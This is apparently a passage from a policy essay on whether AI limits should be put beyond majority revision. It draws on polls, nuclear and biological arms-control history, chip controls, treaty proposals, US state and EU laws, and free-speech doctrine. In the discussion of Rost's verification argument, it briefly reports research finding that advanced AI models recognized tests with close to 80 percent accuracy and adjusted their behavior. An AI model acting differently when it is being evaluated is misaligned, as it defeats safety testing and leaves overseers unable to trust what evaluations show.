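The public is much less sure whom to trust to make the rules. In the same Pew survey, 62 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In a Gallup question that allowed more than one answer, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, and 48 percent wanted the government to do it. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (2025) surveyed 3,513 people, and 88 percent thought it important for the government or regulators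 to be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product.

These answers fit delegation to an agency better than they fit guardianship. People can want experts to test a system and still want elected politicians to decide what counts as a pass. A foreign authority might have more trouble winning public trust. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States, and 27 percent trusted China. A treaty that depended on the United States and China to enforce it would start with little public trust in many of those countries.

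### Support for a rule and support for making it permanent

None of these AI surveys asked whether later voters should be able to repeal the limit, though supporters of entrenchment sometimes cite such polls as if they answered that question. Someone who favors a ban on superhuman AI today might still want the country to be able to reconsider when it knows more, or might distrust any institution powerful enough to make the ban permanent.

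Suppose 70 percent of people support a ban, and half of them also want to require a two-thirds vote to repeal it. If nobody else wants that requirement, only 35 percent of the public supports entrenching the ban. A poll about the ban alone would show twice as much support as there is for entrenchment.

Polls on other subjects show that people can support a policy without wanting to put it in the constitution. In early 2004 the National Annenberg Election Survey found that around three-fifths of Americans opposed letting same-sex couples marry in their state, but fewer than half wanted to amend the Constitution to prohibit it. By about 2011 polls were finding majorities in favor of same-sex marriage, which an amendment would still have prohibited.

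In survey experiments reported in *The Dead Hand of the Past?* (2016), James Zink and Christopher Dawes found that Americans were less likely to support a policy change if it would require a constitutional amendment. Respect for the Constitution may explain part of this, so the result might not carry over to an entrenched statute or a treaty.

Some polling also covers a law that would restrict later decisions about AI. In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a provision to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI rules for ten years. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposed the provision, found voters against it by about three to one. But the provision would have limited regulation, so respondents may have disliked it because they wanted AI regulated rather than because they wanted states to stay free to change their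 minds.

A better survey would describe one specific limit and randomly vary what it would take to repeal it. Some respondents would read that a simple majority in Congress could repeal it, others that repeal required two-thirds, and others that the country would have to leave a treaty. The researchers would need to report opponents' answers separately, because supporters can approve of making a rule they like hard to repeal without accepting that anyone has the right to do so. They could then ask supporters whether they would accept making it equally hard to repeal a rule that required companies to keep building more powerful AI.

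## Studies that compare AI with nuclear and biological hazards

Polls measure only current opinion of AI limits, so researchers who want to know how a limit would hold up over fifty years have mostly turned to the history of nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 of their works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

### What the 43 works are about

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works, then followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about AI and explicitly drew lessons from nuclear technology, strategy or diplomacy. She left out those that made no recommendations or barely discussed the nuclear side. This probably favored authors who find the comparison useful, although many also describe its limits.

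She sorted the works by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival countries, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. None of these categories is about whether voters accept a rule or can change it. The works on domestic regulation deal with audits, regulators' powers, legal liability and accident reports. Some authors worry about fairness, but mostly between countries. For example, they worry that a club of advanced states would shut out everyone else.

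Hatz doesn't count how many works discuss democratic consent, and some may do so in passing. But the literature is mostly about questions other than whether to put AI limits beyond majority revision, even if it is cited in favor of doing so.

Her main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two are very different. Such comparisons can supply concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a country that tried to dominate others through superintelligence would expect them to sabotage its data centers. They can also provide warnings, such as Toby Ord's point that Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project despite its extreme security. An AI developer's key ideas would probably leak too, and rivals would leave it little time, so it should not put off safety research until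 just before it builds a powerful system. History can also make bold proposals easier to take seriously, since American officials once considered giving up their nuclear monopoly.

Hatz also counts finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a useful result. That is reasonable, but this standard is easy to meet, because a comparison can then be useful whether or not it fits. A warning from history can justify caution, but a rule that voters cannot repeal needs more support, including evidence that such rules have worked on a similar problem.

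### How AI differs from the two hazards

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None, since microbes multiply | Many advanced chips for training, far fewer to run a copy |
| Definable forbidden object | A bomb, or a quantity of material | A listed agent, but weapons depend on purpose | No agreed definition |
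| Demonstrated catastrophe | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Natural pandemics and wartime attacks in China | None on that scale |
| State or private control | States at first, companies later for power | States, universities and companies | Mostly companies |
| Detectability | Measurable material, large plants | Small laboratories that look like any other | Visible data centers, but not what they compute |
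| Speed of change | Years or decades | Months or years | Months |
| Civilian use | Electricity and medicine | Medicine, farming and research | Almost every industry |

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) discusses many of these differences between AI and nuclear weapons. It adds that enlarging a nuclear arsenal adds little value once it can survive an attack and retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. Governments may therefore find a limit on AI harder to accept than a limit on warheads.

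Several authors in Hatz's review think agreement on AI is harder because AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima. But the Baruch Plan for international nuclear control failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. If so, even a catastrophe that convinces people a danger is real may not lead their governments to accept the same rule.

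Civilian use matters more for democratic consent. In 1946 almost nobody outside the government used nuclear energy, so the Atomic Energy Act took nothing away from ordinary voters. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI. A limit on only the most advanced systems would let them keep their current tools but might deny them better ones.

Private control also means that companies, rather than the government, keep the secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI knowledge was mostly public, but the leading companies have since stopped publishing many details of how they train their best models. Congress, which created nuclear secrecy by statute, could reduce secrecy about AI by requiring companies to disclose more.

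### Chips and uranium

Many researchers propose controlling the chips that AI needs, because software is hard to inspect. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips. One company in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only one Dutch company sells. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, argue that this gives governments leverage they lack over data or algorithms. Inspectors could count chips much as they now weigh plutonium. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz also covers, thinks verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved, if governments develop the methods in time.

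*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. It also discusses requiring companies that rent out chips to check their customers, as banks must, but points out that this would not cover anyone who owns their own chips.

The comparison with uranium fails more seriously after training. Ten bombs need about ten times as much plutonium as one, but a company that has trained a model, or anyone who steals the file, can make ten copies for almost nothing. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats how cheaply models spread as the key difference between the two technologies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the START I treaty let American and Russian inspectors continuously monitor certain sites and check every vehicle large enough to hold a banned item.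 Vehicle checks like these could miss a trained model, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Chip controls would still do some good if someone stole a model. Running one copy of a large model takes several expensive chips, and running a million copies takes data centers, so a government could keep a thief from using the model on a huge scale. But one copy might be enough for somebody who wants help making a pathogen.

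The number of chips needed for training also keeps falling. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 160 of the same chips in four years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is much more stable because it depends on physics. If a legislature entrenched a limit on the number of chips, the limit would allow more capable models every year without anyone voting to change it.

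*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, would let inspectors continuously monitor large groups of chips. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's round-the-clock surveillance and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing two resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. If inspectors could not be confident that AI chips were doing nothing forbidden, the owner would have to switch them off. By contrast, a government under the Biological Weapons Convention faces no penalty when outsiders cannot tell what its laboratories are doing. However, a false alarm under the draft treaty could interrupt services that many people use.

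### Why biology may be the closer comparison

A trained model spreads more like a microbe than like plutonium. People can cheaply copy a model or grow a microbe, so a thief needs only one sample. Aidinoff and Kaiser contrast the Manhattan Project's enormous secret sites with recombinant DNA research, which scientists could do in an ordinary city laboratory. A small team can likewise modify a published AI model in an ordinary office.

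Purpose is also hard to inspect in both fields. A model that helps a chemist design a drug may help someone else design a poison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with a problem that nuclear inspectors solved. Two Soviet missiles looked the same from outside, but a treaty banned only one of them. The banned missile carried three warheads and the other carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can similarly reveal the purpose of a vaccine laboratory or an AI model. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

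If biology is the better comparison, AI limits will be harder to enforce than the nuclear analogy suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons that hardly any government openly wants, yet it did not stop the Soviet program. AI limits would restrict a technology that many governments and companies want.

Some biological controls could also work for AI. The select agent program checks the people who handle pathogens, and DNA suppliers screen their customers. An AI company could similarly screen people before giving them access to a model's dangerous capabilities, as long as the model stays on the company's own computers.

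*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that governments could bring more scientific expertise into AI safety by copying the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit and the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The support unit is an odd choice because it has about four staff. The advisory board, which regularly reviews whether advances in chemistry affect the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a better model. Governments could copy it without making any rule harder to repeal.

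### Secrecy and the failure of international control

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951, when officials seriously discussed putting nuclear technology under international control. They conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the American plan. The United States wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before it gave anything up. If the talks had then collapsed, it would have kept its bombs and the information. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that the Americans were asking to see both first.

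Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have exposed Soviet military secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe think the two countries would have agreed only in a very different world, such as one where they were equally strong. AI could raise the same problem, since an inspector who can see what a data center computes may also see a company's trade secrets or an army's plans.

They admit that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Later events also suggest that the conflict between inspection and security can ease. By 1988 both superpowers had let inspectors watch their missile plants, which Stalin would never have allowed. But this change took four decades, and by then both had thousands of warheads.

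Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy made officials' own decisions worse. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, convinced Harry Truman that the American monopoly would last for many years. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard expected the Soviet Union to catch up sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly. In January 1946, military planners who did not know the size of the stockpile wrote a war plan that required 196 bombs, when the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

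Groves was not always secretive. In August 1945 he supported publishing an official history of the project, partly to justify its cost. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Some officials also wanted to hide what the bomb did to people. In a later report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw danger in "impressing on our own democratic peoples the horrors of future wars".

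Zaidi and Dafoe also claim that people who don't know a secret often favor cooperation more than insiders do, but the evidence for this is weaker. Most Americans in 1945 wanted to keep the atomic secret, although in October of that year 67 percent also wanted the major powers, including the Soviet Union, to agree never to use the bomb in war. Zaidi and Dafoe also concede that secret diplomacy can help leaders cooperate when their public is hostile, as in Richard Nixon's opening to China.

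Their polling offers a rare comparison between the public and an insider. In October 1947, about 60 percent of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity, while Groves thought a Soviet bomb was many years away. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, so both were wrong in opposite directions, and having far more information did not make Groves a much better judge.

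### An IAEA for AI

Despite this history, many people still want an international agency for AI modeled on the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses Robinson's 2025 proposal that the United States and China start negotiating immediately and create such an agency by 2028. It also discusses Klein and Patrick's work on whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain could apply to AI, with countries that lack advanced AI accepting limits in exchange for a share of its benefits.

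How fair such a treaty seemed would depend on what it banned. If it let the United States and China keep developing systems that others could not, it would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other countries could complain of the same inequality. A treaty that banned superintelligence for every country would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. The leading countries would then have to give up the most and would probably be the hardest to persuade.

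Wasil and colleagues looked for lessons in five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on weapons and related technology. They argue that the Biological Weapons Convention failed to detect the Soviet biological weapons program because it lacked strong verification, and they conclude that an AI agreement would need it.

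That is probably right, but inspections do not guarantee compliance, as Iraq's secret nuclear program showed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused member cannot refuse. No member has used this power. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Inspectors discovered this, and members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council.

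Wasil and colleagues also found that requiring everyone's agreement makes rules hard to update. Russia has blocked changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's export lists, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. Slow updates would matter even more for AI, because a list could be out of date within months. But the study covered only arrangements that governments managed to create, so its cases cannot show why other attempts failed. Its lessons are also about relations between governments, not about what a government owes its voters.

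Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, comes closer to that question by rating the IAEA's safeguards as strong, adequate, strained or failing on standards from political theory. One standard is legitimacy, which in Rost's sense requires reasons that the people bound by a rule could reasonably accept, so it tests for justified authority rather than public legitimacy. Rost rates the safeguards' legitimacy as adequate because nearly every country has consented to them but enforcement is uneven.

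Rost rates accountability under nuclear rules as strong. Inspectors can measure what a government has done, the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors can demand an explanation, and the Security Council can impose penalties, though Rost acknowledges that consequences can take decades. The rating seems too generous after Iran, where inspectors are shut out of the bombed sites and the Security Council veto makes further penalties unlikely.

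Rost rates the safeguards against domination as strained. Domination here means that some parties can interfere with others who have no effective way to object. The permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons and help deny them to everyone else. Rost separately criticizes the right to withdraw because it makes violations harder to correct. But that right also protects countries from being dominated. If members could never leave, the treaty might make violations easier to correct but protect members less from domination. Anyone who wants an AI treaty without an exit would have to defend that tradeoff.

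Rost designed the standards and made all the ratings alone, and says that other people might rate borderline cases differently. The argument about verification does not depend on the ratings. A test can show that an AI model can do something dangerous, but it cannot prove that the model is unable to. Nuclear inspectors similarly cannot prove that a country has no hidden plant. A government may deceive inspectors, but its plutonium weighs the same during an inspection as at any other time. In research that Rost cites, however, advanced AI models recognized tests with accuracy approaching 80 percent and adjusted their behavior.

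### Can experts police themselves?

AI companies could avoid many of these difficulties if the public trusted them to limit themselves, but Aidinoff and Kaiser argue from past technologies that self-policing by experts is never enough to sustain public trust. In 1939, for example, Leo Szilard asked physicists not to publish their work on nuclear fission, but he had no way to make them comply. When American papers became scarce, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues took this as a sign of weapons work and pressed their government harder to begin its own.

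The lie detector shows how a technology can spread beyond its inventors' control. John Larson, who worked with the police in Berkeley, California, tested his version on a real crime in 1921. Newspapers loved it. A judge rejected lie detector evidence in a murder case the next year, but employers still came to use the machines widely. In 1983 a congressional research office found little scientific evidence that they worked, and estimated that Americans outside the federal government took more than a million tests a year, mostly for jobs.

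A defender of experts could cite the same cases. In 1974 few people outside molecular biology knew enough to see a danger in recombinant DNA, so the warning had to come from biologists. Even the Cambridge review board mostly accepted the federal guidelines that resulted from the biologists' advice. Scientists and judges were skeptical of the lie detector, while police chiefs, newspapers and employers were enthusiastic about it. Wider public involvement might have spread the machines faster.

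The reply shows that experts can start a system of controls and sometimes judge a technology better than the public does, but not that they can sustain the system, since a voluntary pause cannot stop a competitor who refuses to join. AI companies also have much more money at stake than the biologists did in 1974. Rost rates the companies' voluntary commitments as failing on both legitimacy and accountability, because the companies write the rules and judge their own compliance.

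Aidinoff and Kaiser instead want specialists and members of the public to review the rules regularly as the technology changes. This gives little support to entrenchment, because the reviews would be pointless if nobody could act on the findings.

### What the differences imply for insulation

AI's broad civilian use is probably the biggest problem for anyone who wants to insulate AI limits from majority revision. Few voters lose anything when inspectors guard plutonium, but a limit on AI might delay a medicine or put someone out of work. Officials who enforced it would be deciding who gains and who loses, a choice Paul Tucker thinks legislators should make. The lack of a demonstrated catastrophe is another problem. Experts disagree about how large the danger is, so they have a weaker claim to overrule everyone else.

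The ease of copying AI models strengthens the case for putting limits beyond majority revision, at least for rules on releasing models. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but a government that wrongly blocks a release can allow it later. Wrongly allowing a release is therefore a practical example of the irreversible errors that worry Nick Bostrom. The argument is much weaker for rules on how people use a model that stays on a company's computers, because the company can usually change it or switch it off.

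Private control gives lawmakers a reason to protect regulators from companies. A company racing its rivals may want to be careful and still cut corners, which is the kind of commitment problem that Tucker thinks an independent agency can solve. But a regulator can be independent of companies and still answer to voters. In the polls, most voters wanted stricter rules on AI.

Rapid change is a reason to delegate decisions and not to entrench them. Congress may be too slow to respond to a new danger, and a fixed limit could soon be far too loose or needlessly strict. The select agent program offers a possible compromise, since Congress requires a list and officials decide what belongs on it. A law on AI could require a safety review before any company releases a dangerous model and let an agency update the definition of "dangerous". Congress could still repeal the law by an ordinary vote.

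## AI limits in force or proposed, and how each can be revised

AI companies and governments have adopted some limits on AI and have often revised them within months. The table covers a company policy, an accord between the White House and six companies, two American state laws and a European law.

| Instrument | Who made it | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | Its board | As soon as the board votes |
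| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The president and six companies | Each company, for itself | At once |
| RAISE Act | New York's legislature and governor | The same | Days |
| SB 315 | Illinois's legislature and governor | The same | Days to pass, sometimes months to take effect |
| AI Act | The European Parliament and the EU's member governments | The same, if the European Commission proposes it | About eight months for the changes of 2026 |

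### A company policy and a voluntary accord

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and pledged in it to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

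Anthropic argued that pausing on its own would do little good if less careful rivals carried on. That may be true, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Its board can change the policy without a public vote, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can elect most of the directors.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. Each signatory promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this work. A company could abandon the accord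 without breaking any law, although Donald Trump called it "almost like a constitution", which is usually the hardest law in a country to change.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that without rules for auditors, careless firms will undercut careful ones. He would profit from such rules, but his argument has merit. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress set up a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies.

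On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and set their first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Abandoning these promises might still have consequences for a company. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Someone harmed by an AI model might therefore cite the accord in a lawsuit.

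Trump had already asked for voluntary cooperation in a June executive order on giving the government early access to powerful models. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), a draft gave officials 90 days to review a model, but the signed order gave them 30 after the industry objected. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing its framework for the most advanced models and that smaller developers were unhappy with this. The secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge how the reviews work, which insulates the rules from public pressure even though they are voluntary.

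### State and European laws

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did early in 2026. The bill first passed would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed this prohibition, the only firm one in the bill, before it applied to anyone. The final law mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

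Illinois legislators can amend SB 315, the state's law on advanced AI developers, by a majority of each house. An amendment passed after 31 May normally cannot take effect before the following June unless three-fifths of each house agree, a rule that applies to every Illinois law. Illinois voters cannot repeal a statute by referendum, so those who dislike SB 315 have to elect different legislators.

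The EU's AI Act is harder for any one electorate to change. Only the European Commission can formally propose an amendment, and both the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments must approve it. If most Irish voters turned against the Act, Ireland could stop being bound by it only by leaving the EU.

Even so, European politicians have already changed the AI Act substantially. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to begin, and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery.

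Some parts of the AI Act can change faster than others. The Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies partly by the number of calculations used in training. The Commission can revise that number by itself, although Parliament or the member governments can block the revision within three months. The Commission must also consider every year whether the list of forbidden practices needs amending. A majority in one member country cannot undo the Act alone.

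### The dispute over federal preemption

Congress could override the American state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

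A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and it is doubtful that the Federal Trade Commission can override one for him. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt some state laws that conflicted with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

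Political pressure has sometimes been enough to stop a proposed AI limit. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, belongs to the president's party.

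A bipartisan House draft released in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia later said of such a provision, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The technology industry replies that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules and that multiple sets hurt small companies most.

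The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from adding risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties for developers of the largest models. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would preempt only weaker state laws. A majority in New York could make the state's rules on these duties stricter under Trahan's version, but not under the original bill.

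Courts might struggle to decide whether a state law is weaker than the federal law. For example, if the federal law required an audit every year and a report within 15 days of an incident, a state law that required an audit every two years and a report within three days would be weaker on audits but stricter on reports.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes. Democrats won both houses in November and will hold 56 Senate seats from January, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump could veto any bill they passed. If neither party can pass its own version, the state laws will stay in force.

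### Nuclear secrets in AI models

The Atomic Energy Act may already restrict what AI models can reveal about nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that if a chatbot explained how to build a bomb, its developer might be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had only combined public sources, as Howard Morland did for *The Progressive*. Federal officials could subpoena the developer to examine the model's answers.

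Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors could use a company's published warnings about nuclear risks as evidence that the company had reason to believe a disclosure would harm the United States. That would be awkward, because a company that never warned anyone would be harder to prosecute.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if users can extract nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights may be Restricted Data from the moment of training. Users can remove any filter once the weights are public, but a company that keeps its model on its own computers can filter the answers, so perhaps only unfiltered answers would be secret.

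Taken literally, this would mean that the engineers who made such a model and everyone who downloaded it possessed nuclear secrets. The government would presumably not prosecute them all. But the secretary of energy, who can personally declare privately produced information to be Restricted Data, might be able to stop a model's release without asking for public comment. The secretary could not fully explain why, because the explanation would reveal which answers were dangerous. Congress wrote the law in 1954 to control knowledge of bombs and reactors, and never voted for such a power over AI.

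Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and explain how developers should test their models. They note that a few large companies may be able to settle such questions privately with officials, but smaller ones need a public procedure.

Even if the Act displaces state rules, as they argue, it covers only nuclear information, so a state could still regulate models that help people make biological weapons or break into computers.

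Zhang and Henderson end by questioning whether secrecy is the right tool. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if AI models let many people do the same, governments should concentrate on the steps that come after design. Plutonium is an obvious place to start, because a model cannot supply it.

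### Free speech and licensing

Some people want Congress to go further and classify AI research itself, as it did nuclear research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider how American courts would respond. They doubt the legal case for secrecy. Their doubts carry some weight because they support classifying AI research and licensing AI models, and Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

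Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance violates the First Amendment. To justify such an order, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The judge in the *Progressive* case could cite what nuclear bombs had done, but a judge asked to suppress a paper on training AI more efficiently would have no similar disaster to cite, and many people would have to act on the paper before anyone came to harm.

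A requirement to get a license before releasing a model has a better chance of being upheld in court. Mark and Scher explain that the government may require permission in advance if it sets clear standards, decides promptly, lets applicants go to court, and has to justify a refusal. The Supreme Court set several of these conditions in 1965, in a case about film censorship in Maryland.

Courts might not treat a model as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 because programmers read such code to exchange ideas, but it did not hold that all software is speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms are probably protected because engineers write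 and discuss them, and that weights probably are not because nobody reads them. If so, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop a researcher from explaining how to build one.

If courts treated a model's output as speech, the government would need an especially strong reason to restrict it. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case about an organization that wanted to teach two banned terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Supreme Court let the government forbid this without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could justify blocking a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons. They are less sure that it would cover the danger of people losing control of AI, which a court might find too speculative.

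Congress would also have to act first. The Supreme Court now requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher find no existing law that gives an agency such power over AI in general. Even with a new law, the agency might be slow, because a proposed rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, then usually 30 to 60 days in public comment, followed by up to another 90 days of White House review.

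Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from most of the normal rulemaking procedure. But the comment period gives the public its formal chance to object, and ranchers and laboratories used it to get Brucella off the select agent list. A regulator without a comment period could keep up with AI more easily but would have less claim to public consent. Agencies can already skip comments when they have good cause, so Congress could keep the normal procedure for ordinary changes.

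The First Amendment is the hardest rule in this dispute to change, since changing it takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. It mostly protects people who want to publish, so courts could block efforts to keep dangerous AI research secret even if a large majority of Americans supported them.

### Treaty proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which draws partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. Governments would limit the number of calculations anyone may use to train a model. They would register advanced chips, require sellers to check their customers, restrict exports and production, and audit data centers.

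An expert panel would regularly revise the limit as training became more efficient. Suppose a model trained with ten units of computing scored 80 percent on a set of tests, and two years later another scored the same with one unit. The panel could then cut the limit to a tenth of its previous level. An experiment that a university performed legally in 2027 might therefore be forbidden in 2029. How low to set the limit is partly a value judgment, and Robert Dahl would not have left such judgments to experts.

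The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. It copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exit clause but lengthens the notice period from three months to twelve. During that year, the departing country would have to help inspectors ensure that it could not build forbidden systems after leaving. This closes the loophole that North Korea used, but it also leaves the right to withdraw with little practical effect. A newly elected government that wanted to train a larger model could renounce the treaty and still be unable to train one.

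Who sits on the deciding body and how its rules can be changed would both affect whose consent counted. The IAEA's 35-member Board reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and members elect the rest. An AI agency built the same way would almost certainly seat the United States and China permanently, while most other countries would have to wait for an elected seat. Changing this later could be very hard. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

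The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster method for changing its lists of chemicals. If its executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days later. If any member objects, the change goes to a vote of the members, so no government can veto it alone. Members used this procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in Salisbury, England, the year before. An AI treaty could put its computing limit in a similar list and keep the basic prohibition in the main text.

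AI limits could differ most from the nuclear precedent in how they are enforced. The IAEA relies on the Security Council to punish violations. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest building some AI limits into chips, for example by making a chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new license. The body that issued the licenses could then punish a country by not renewing them. But it could also shut down data centers that hospitals and banks depend on, so it would have the kind of power that Elaine Scarry objects to presidents having. Many of these chip designs do not exist yet.

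Governments already limit computing through export controls, which have proved easy to change. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped (Lau and colleagues). Some members of Congress now want to ban sales of the most advanced chips to China permanently, but a later Congress could repeal such a ban by an ordinary vote.

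### Competing designs

People who want AI limits to be very hard to revise worry mainly about competition. Anthropic dropped its pledge because of its rivals, the White House cut its review period after the industry objected, and Nvidia got its export licenses by lobbying. These advocates conclude that a limit will last only if nobody under such pressure can lift it, so they want a treaty that is hard to amend or leave.

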